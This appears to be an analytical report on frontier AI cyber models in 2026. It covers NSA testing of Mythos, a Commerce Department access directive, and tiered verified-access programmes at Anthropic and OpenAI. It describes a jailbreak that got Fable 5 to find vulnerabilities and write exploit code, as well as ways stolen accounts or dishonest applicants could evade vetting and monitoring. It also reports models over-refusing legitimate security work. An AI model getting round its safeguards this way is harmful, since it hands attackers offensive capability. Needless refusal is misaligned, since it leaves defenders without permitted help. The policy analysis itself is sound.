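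Rudd's comparison with weeks may mean that human testers could also get into these systems, only more slowly. Some anonymous commenters on Hacker News made a similar argument, saying that classified systems rely mainly on isolation and often run old commercial software behind it. They offered no proof. If they are right, the test results reflect the weakness of the systems as much as the ability of Mythos, and mainly show that the model saves time.

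### Whether an outsider could repeat the result

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has full use of Mythos and wants the ministry's shipping plans. For the service to repeat the result from outside, the attack would have to go roughly like this:

1. The service buys the document-conversion program and has Mythos search it for flaws at home.
2. Mythos writes an exploit, and the service tests it on its own copy until it works reliably.
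3. The service gets the exploit onto the classified network, perhaps by hiding it in an update from a supplier that the ministry trusts.
4. The exploit finds the plans without further guidance, because Mythos can no longer see what is happening. The alternative is to smuggle in a model that can run on the ministry's own machines.
5. The service gets the plans back out, and nobody notices.

There is good evidence for the work done at home. Mythos had already found many zero-days in widely used software, and the NSA's use of PHP suggests that at least some software on classified networks can be studied in the same way. There is no evidence for the later steps. The officials' accounts don't mention Mythos crossing onto an isolated network or carrying anything out of one. The fourth step also limits the model's ability to react to what it finds, which is much of what makes it useful.

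An insider's version is shorter:

1. The network's owner installs Mythos on the network, or on a replica, and gives it an account.
2. Mythos maps the network, reads settings files, and looks for outdated software and stored passwords.
3. The testers answer its questions and restart it when it gets stuck. Security staff leave it alone because they know about the exercise.
4. Within hours Mythos has found flaws in most of the systems it was given, and the results reach Rudd.

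The officials' accounts fit this version much better, since they describe an authorised exercise that Anthropic and the agencies ran together on internal networks. This version also explains how a model that often failed to finish the UK's practice network could produce a result that impressed the head of the NSA, because the networks' owner supplied the access and perhaps the expertise.

This is only partly reassuring, because a foreign service that has recruited an employee, or that broke in years ago and stayed hidden, already has some of what the testers had. If it could get a capable model running inside the network, it might find in hours what would otherwise take weeks. It would still have to avoid the security staff, who have no reason to intervene in an authorised exercise.

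### What the test says about obtaining such a tool

Even if Warner's sentence were completely accurate, it would describe only what Mythos can do, not who can get it. The agencies had the model because Anthropic gave it to them. Outsiders could not apply to join the NSA's testing team, and ordinary customers could not buy the model the team was using. Much of the alarm online came from treating a powerful tool held by the government as if it were already available to strangers.

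The test also doesn't show that only Mythos could have done this. The AP story, as the Winnipeg Free Press printed it, describes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. But they were asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, which gave them a reason to play down Mythos's abilities, and they were describing security work in general rather than this test.

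To learn who else could have found these flaws, the agencies would have had to give a public model the same access, help and targets. Restricting Mythos would have done little to protect the systems' owners if the public model had found the same flaws in two days instead of a few hours, but a great deal if it had found none. No such comparison appears in the published accounts. Joshi's source said the NSA's red teams later lost their access to Mythos, so they may not have been able to run one afterwards.

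## The US directive of June 2026 and the government's power over access

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order about foreign users that, for 18 days, limited who could use Anthropic's two strongest models. Because of the order, parts of the NSA lost access to the newest version of Mythos. Ten days before the order, President Trump had promised that the government's vetting of AI models would be voluntary.

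### From the executive order to the shutdown

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework in which developers could show the government their strongest models before release. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

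On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. When these blocked a risky request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval.

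At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department did not publish it, but Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies. Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed an individual licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers.

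### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, known as a deemed export. Anthropic therefore would have needed to know each user's nationality to comply, because blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If Harrow Freight's programmers had shared a company subscription to Fable 5, Anthropic would have known who paid for it but not which of them held foreign passports.

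Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organisations Anthropic had approved. But Anthropic could approve an organisation without knowing its employees' nationalities, and Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries. When Lutnick later exempted some of these organisations, he expressly included their foreign employees, which suggests workforces of mixed nationality had been part of the problem.

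NSA employees must be US citizens, so the directive did not forbid them to use Mythos 5, but they lost access when Anthropic switched the model off. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the agency had been using the latest version and was among those affected, while Defense One reports that parts of it lost access. Other teams may have kept using Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Perhaps the company could have kept Mythos 5 running for the few customers, such as the NSA, able to certify that every user was American. Anthropic has said publicly only that it could not check nationality.

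### The jailbreak and the fear behind it

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

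Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but he gave Anthropic no specific evidence for this. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible worry about a China-linked group, based on anonymous sources and unconfirmed. The administration also said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

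Anthropic replied on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. It distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills and which no tester had yet found for Fable 5. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

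Anthropic's fuller second account, on 30 June, disclosed the exploit code, which its first statement had not mentioned. By then the company had tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from this result. But the tests are specific, and the government has published no technical assessment to compare them with. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the directive and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. The available evidence suggests that Amazon had found a gap in Fable 5's filters but had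 not reached the hacking skills that set Mythos 5 apart.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because it poses an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

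Commerce often sends private letters of this kind about chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds nothing new in the method but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Mayer Brown, a law firm, raises several doubts about it:

- **The controlled item.** Commerce appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, separately from its weights or source code. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was.
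- **Remote access.** A customer of Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model stays where it is. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised that using cloud software remotely, without receiving technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
- **The countries covered.** The rules on military intelligence apply to particular countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used them to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

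Commerce might have a better argument if it limited its claim to the models' offensive output, a narrower reading of the order that Mayer Brown suggests. A working exploit does leave the server and cross a border, while the model stays on the server. But this reading would hardly justify stopping a foreign customer from using Fable 5 to draft a contract.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick about the legal authority, technical evaluations and review process behind the directive (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer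 with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce withdrew it before a court decided whether the department had the power to issue it.

The legal doubts did little to help Anthropic in the short term, because it faced penalties at once and would have needed weeks to get a judgment. The government therefore had more power in practice than the legal arguments for that power would suggest.

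### The Pentagon dispute and the treatment of OpenAI

Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, which followed the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction blocking parts of that designation and of the order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products, and the government appealed. Just Security notes that, because of this history, some people speculated that the June directive was also aimed specifically at Anthropic.

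OpenAI's experience is partial evidence against that. On 26 June the company limited three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were, so Anthropic was not the only developer the administration was restricting. But the government made its request to OpenAI before the release, whereas it ordered Anthropic to act three days after Anthropic's release and threatened prosecution. The earlier dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, though none of this proves that it motivated them.

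### The experts' letter and the best case for the directive

On 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the directive on both models. More than 80 people had signed the letter by the next day, and the total later passed 100.

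According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories said Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi had capabilities similar to those the jailbreak had exposed. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled a review of code for security flaws, which the government should not treat as an offensive capability. According to the Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, they also warned that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" while America's adversaries were advancing quickly.

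The letter's arguments are in some tension. Defenders would lose little by switching to other models if those are nearly as good as Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is much better, defenders lose more, but the argument that the government had nothing special to protect is weaker. The letter is most convincing about the jailbreak, where Anthropic's tests support it, but how far other models had caught up in general is a separate question.

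The best case for the directive holds even if the Amazon jailbreak was not serious. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and thought someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Three days after the release, officials heard that researchers had already got past one safeguard, and they could not know how far the next group would get. Pausing access was reversible, unlike letting a foreign intelligence service obtain exploits. The voluntary framework was not yet in place, so officials used an existing law. Despite its doubts about the law, Mayer Brown sees a factual basis in the public record for the concern about foreign military intelligence.

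That is a reasonable argument for pausing Fable 5 for a few days while technical staff examined the report, but a weaker one for including Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had vetted. The leak through a vendor in April gave officials reason to distrust that vetting, but the right response to a leak is to find and close it, and the Amazon report was about something else. Nationality was also a poor way to sort safe users from dangerous ones. If Anthropic had been able to apply the rule as written, it would have barred a French hospital's security team from Fable 5 while letting an American criminal keep using it.

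### How access returned

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations named in an annex to his letter, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic had drawn up its own list of defenders in April, but a cabinet secretary controlled the new one, and Axios reports that he reserved the right to change it "at any time".

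On 30 June he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the two models no longer needed a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

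Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. It promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards. It also promised them computing power and technical staff to help with testing. It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Still, it is a lot to offer after a dispute over one narrow jailbreak, and the government seems to have wanted more control over future releases at least as much as a better filter on this one. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

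### The voluntary vetting scheme

The government already had some early access to models by agreement. On 5 May, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026), developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government can take part, including in classified settings. Agencies can then measure what a model can do if a jailbreak works, which a test of the public version might miss.

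Trump's June order added a larger scheme and gave the NSA a central role in it. Agencies develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose which trusted partners get it next.

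Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company gave the government a model on 1 September and the government used all 30 days, selected defenders would get the model around 1 October, and the public might wait longer.

The White House presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit models, as OpenAI and Google were already doing.

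The administration did not publish the framework, so its details come from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and employees face limits on using them. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own employees. If she is right, the review would also restrict how a company can use an unreleased model internally.

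The scheme appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. Their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. The exclusion also troubles American companies that publish weights, because customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from left and right wanted the scheme's text published. The text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear, among other things, which models the scheme covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. If sharing were banned, an ally such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models, would lose early warning of what they can do.

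In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The official did not say which companies were taking part. An agency that has to judge models needs to see them, including those that might fall below the threshold. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own use for a model that is good at hacking. Trump's order calls for restrictions on how the government may use the models it receives. Without the text of the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a submitted model in its own operations, or whether "access" could include the weights.

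Critics doubt that the scheme is truly voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary "in form", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described it to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". The June directive makes their view more plausible. A developer may decline to submit a model, but it now knows that a letter from the Commerce Secretary may lead to its product being withdrawn the same day. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act would instead put oversight in a civilian agency, where, she argued, people can see and question it.

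### Who can restrict a model

The strongest legal power the government has claimed is the power to require a licence before foreigners use a model, which it used in June. Commerce withdrew the order but did not give up the claim. The government has no obvious equivalent power over Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified nationality in advance could keep serving Americans under a similar order, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people. The government can also prosecute people who use AI to break into computers and decide which models its own agencies buy, although the courts are still working out the limits on those purchasing decisions in the Pentagon case.

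Most of the government's other influence depends on developers' agreement. No law cited in the order or the directive requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model, remove its safeguards for testers, or let officials help choose its first users. Developers have agreed to these things partly because they want good relations with a government that can hurt them. The arrangement has grown since the summer, and by December Anthropic was reviewing applicants for its highest level of access together with the government. Because the arrangement has no statute behind it, a later administration could drop it or ask for more without going to Congress.

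The companies decide everything else, including whether to release a model, what its safeguards block, how much it costs, and which customers to approve when the government has not asked to be involved. In June Anthropic also decided how to comply with the directive, and the NSA lost its access because Anthropic chose to switch both models off for everybody.

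## Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until October 2026, security teams could give Mythos their own instructions only if Anthropic had picked their employer for Project Glasswing. On 6 October, Anthropic began taking applications for Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered one level of access to the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI had split its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains that defenders wanted such programmes because frontier models were refusing many of their requests, as developers feared helping criminals.

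### Anthropic's three tiers

Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program includes the current Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its safeguards, which "block most cyber work" on its public models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The terms below come from Anthropic's guidance for applicants.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
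|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, building offensive tools, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
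| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Individuals have to show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Organisations must also declare that they have certain security controls. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (more than a password at login) and replacement of API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived API keys are no longer allowed. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins, company email accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outbound network connections,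 and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules, but for others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's declaration.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must prove that they have permission to test critical systems, such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks, and must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating a power station is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most such operators.

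Glasswing's existing members also move to Specialized Access, although many of them joined to check their own software. If the standard limit applies to them, a company with thousands of engineers gets 25 Specialized Access places and has to put everyone else in a lower tier. In Anthropic's developer console, each administrator takes up a place. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

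In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline by flooding it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It normally logs members' activity to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

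Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, much like the work allowed in Anthropic's lowest tier. Daybreak Red is for authorised penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. In August, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2% of a set of advanced offensive requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95%.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also varies the choice of model. As of the end of November, OpenAI's rules were as follows.

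| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users in an organisation that also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
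| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

To get fewer refusals, a Blue user has to switch from GPT-6.2 Astra to an older or smaller model such as GPT-6 Sol.

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI verifies their identity and requires a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI also turns off password logins and the usual ways of recovering an account, so someone who loses every key may never get back in. These rules began applying to existing users on 1 October.

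An organisation's administrator submits the application and describes the intended work. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and how well the applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours companies with many customers. OpenAI's guidance gives no target for review times and no limit on users. Red requires further approval and stronger controls. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), these controls include single sign-on and multi-factor authentication enforced by the organisation's own login system.

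In August, OpenAI said that both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as exceptions.

Even after approval, the ordinary safeguards apply by default. An administrator has to enable reduced refusals for particular people or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then has to switch them on.

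### GPT-6 Cyber and its December successor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. In July, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol had developed fewer than a fifth as many Linux exploits.

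OpenAI rates the model "Critical" and at first offered it only to selected Red customers. It said all Red customers would get access within weeks, but at the end of November its guidance still required separate approval. Customers also had to list the internet addresses they would connect from, which makes a stolen key harder to use elsewhere. TrustList gives the price as $20 per million tokens sent to the model and $100 per million it produces, slightly less than Anthropic's April price for Mythos Preview.

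On 1 December OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) says the model is better at security tasks, uses fewer tokens and is "coming soon" to Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out AI models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), says eligible customers would get early access through Bedrock and OpenAI's own products. OpenAI gave no date for a wider release, no price and no test results.

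The announcement changed little about who qualifies. The practical change that day was that eligible AWS customers could now use the older model, GPT-6 Cyber, on Bedrock with Red access. OpenAI also offered up to $25 million in credits to companies in essential services. That is enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each, and they have to spend the credits by 31 March 2027.

### Three applicants

Anthropic accepts independent bug hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws in companies' software, for Defense Access if they have a paid plan and pass the identity check. It aims to decide within two days. It treats bug hunting under a reward programme's rules as the hunter's own internal work, so they need no further permission. They can then use Mythos to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, though on the cheapest paid plan they have to buy extra credits to do so.

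She runs into difficulty when a company asks her to prove that the flaw is serious. Anthropic permits "validation" in her tier but puts exploit development in Red Team Access, and a convincing proof often is a small exploit, so she should expect some refusals. Anthropic's scheme is still clearly better for her than OpenAI's Daybreak. She can get Blue with a security key and an identity check, but OpenAI likewise lists proof-of-concept exploits under Red, for which she cannot apply. She would also be working with GPT-6 Sol instead of the newest model.

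Now suppose a penetration-testing firm with six employees wants to test Harrow Freight's network. For Red Team Access, Anthropic will accept a recent credit in the firm's own name for a flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, or one of several industry memberships and accreditations. A firm with none of these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
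- at least two testers with offensive security certificates;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The firm also needs the security controls, including background checks on its staff. While it waits, it gets Defense Access if it meets the conditions for it.

Approval for Red Team Access still doesn't let the firm work for Harrow, because Anthropic's standard approval covers only an organisation's own systems. The firm has to apply again to offer a "managed service", in which its staff operate Claude and Harrow receives only a finished report that the staff have reviewed. The second application takes about another week. The firm can do this, but the paperwork will be a bigger burden for a six-person business than for a large consultancy.

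OpenAI's rules are less clear about the same firm. They allow tests on someone else's systems if the tester has explicit authorisation, which Harrow could give. They also restrict Daybreak to internal use, forbid "customer-facing workflows" and direct firms with outside customers to a separate partner programme. The firm would be wise to get a written answer from OpenAI before using Red on a client's network.

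The last applicant is a government team with legal authority to test a power grid. Anthropic asks a government red team for its name, leader and approximate size, confirmation that someone responsible for the systems authorises each test in advance, and proof of skill such as certificates or a redacted report. This could be enough for Red Team Access. To attack the grid itself, the team needs Specialized Access, which requires the joint review and has no deadline. The team may have to start with a lower tier and test office computers while it waits. Even with full approval, it is not allowed to cause physical damage, so it could show that it had reached a substation's controls but not use them to burn out a transformer.

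OpenAI has an application form for governments but no separate tier for critical infrastructure. In its guidance, OpenAI describes the form as a way to request Daybreak, but elsewhere it says Red is available only to approved business and enterprise organisations. It is therefore unclear from the published rules whether a government team can get Red, and after that GPT-6 Cyber. A grid operator that is a company would have a clearer path, since it could apply for Red as a business.

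### Access through other companies' products

Harrow itself may not need to apply anywhere. Since August, Anthropic has let companies on its Enterprise plan run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security. An employee selects a collection of code, and the product lists each suspected flaw with its type, severity and a suggested fix. The employee cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit, and a person has to approve every patch.

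Anthropic also lets security firms sell services and products built on its models. Besides the managed services described above, it accepts applications for "constrained products", tools that customers use for defensive work without directing the model or seeing its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers prompt a model with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI has a similar scheme. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, and says access to the model stays with the partner. Cloudflare, for example, uses OpenAI's models to prioritize flaws on customers' websites and propose patches, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*.

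These products reach companies that could not staff a red team. The products' safety depends partly on what customers receive, which is often more than a patch. Sophos, another partner, uses the models to verify "exploit paths" and cites the evidence for each verdict. That evidence helps an honest customer decide what to fix, but it would also save an attacker some work.

A customer might also scan someone else's software. Anthropic describes Claude Security as scanning "code you own", but anyone can copy an open-source program into a private folder. The flaws Mythos finds there also exist in every other copy. The risk is smaller than with direct access because the customer still has to write the exploit without Mythos. However, finding an unknown flaw is valuable in itself.

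### Mythos for US public-sector teams

On 30 November Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified US public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government work. Teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program. Mythos had not previously been available in GovCloud, which is the first place where approved customers may use it on material covered by ITAR, the US rules on exports of military technology.

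An agency could use it to look for chains of flaws across several of its systems. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, tried something similar under Glasswing. One analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, across 138 collections of code, in 12 days. The company says a larger team would have needed several months without the model.

GovCloud handles unclassified work, so the offer does not put Mythos on the classified networks where the NSA had used it. The offer does address part of the problem that shut the model down in June, when Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. US citizens operate the GovCloud infrastructure, and organisations that handle ITAR material already have to control which foreigners can see it. Those organisations would probably find it easier than most customers to keep using Mythos under a similar order.

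Anthropic may see less of what these teams do. Elsewhere on Bedrock, it limits the programme to organisations exempt from its data-retention rules, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated misuse warnings. If the same arrangement applies in GovCloud, Anthropic will depend more on the agencies to monitor their own staff.

### How many users, and from which countries

Neither company publishes how many people or organisations it has approved or rejected. The best available figure is Bloomberg's count of about 200 organisations with access to Mythos on 2 June, four months before Anthropic opened the new tiers. If all of those organisations moved to Specialized Access under the standard limit, they would have at most 5,000 users. Defense Access is probably much larger, but it has no default limit, so nobody outside Anthropic can make even a rough estimate of this kind for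 it.

There is even less information about OpenAI. Its list of partners includes companies that sell products based on the models, but doesn't show how many organisations have Blue or Red. Shao describes the first users of GPT-6 Cyber only as a small handful of approved customers. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were already using it by early November.

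Neither company publishes a list of countries whose citizens or organisations can get approval. Anthropic's identity check accepts passports and national identity cards, and Glasswing already had foreign members, so the programme is not limited to Americans. Only the GovCloud offer is explicitly for US teams. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil would have to apply to find out whether it could get access, and if rejected, it might not learn whether nationality was the reason.

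### Stolen accounts

A criminal who takes over a vetted user's account gets the reduced safeguards without passing any check. The physical keys that OpenAI requires individuals to use are a good defence against the most common method, a fake login page that collects passwords. They do less against malicious software on the user's computer, which can send requests once the user has logged in. Anthropic asks users in its two upper tiers, but not those with Defense Access, to use devices that their organisation controls.

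Until 15 December, someone who stole a Defense Access key from an Anthropic customer could use it for up to seven days. That is a long time with a model as fast as Mythos, although Anthropic's filters in that tier should still block much offensive work. The companies also monitor use and can cut off an account. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user, so an intruder at a ten-person company with Defense Access can target the bookkeeper's account instead of the security specialist's.

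Reports suggested that a contractor's employee helped the outsiders in the April leak of Mythos Preview. If so, login rules would not have prevented it. The upper tiers' limits on users and devices make such sharing harder to do and easier to notice, but they cannot stop an approved employee from running a request for a friend and passing on the answer.

### Dishonest applicants

Identity checks show who an applicant is but not what the applicant intends. A criminal with a real passport and no public record of wrongdoing could pass as a bug hunter, and Anthropic is unlikely to investigate each individual deeply with a two-day review target. A foreign intelligence service could do better by setting up or buying a small testing firm, since it could supply two certified employees, a year-old registration and a client reference.

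To reduce misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI limit what each level of trust unlocks and monitor users after granting access. A bug hunter with bad intentions can get Mythos but not, in principle, its help with writing attack tools. A fake firm seeking that help must give Anthropic real names, devices and documents, which deters ordinary criminals but perhaps not a state. OpenAI also uses identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations.

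Monitoring is most useful against crude misuse, such as a request to encrypt a hospital's files for ransom, and much less useful when an attack looks like an authorised test. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that somebody with authority has approved each test. It could be sure of this only by contacting the system's owner, which its published procedure does not include.

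Anthropic gives its strongest model to the least-vetted approved users, those in Defense Access, and relies on filters to block its dangerous capabilities, so a jailbreak could expose a great deal. OpenAI doesn't give Blue users its Cyber models, so a dishonest user who got past the remaining safeguards would still have a model without the specialised training. OpenAI's approach is safer against this risk, but it also keeps honest individuals from using the Cyber models.

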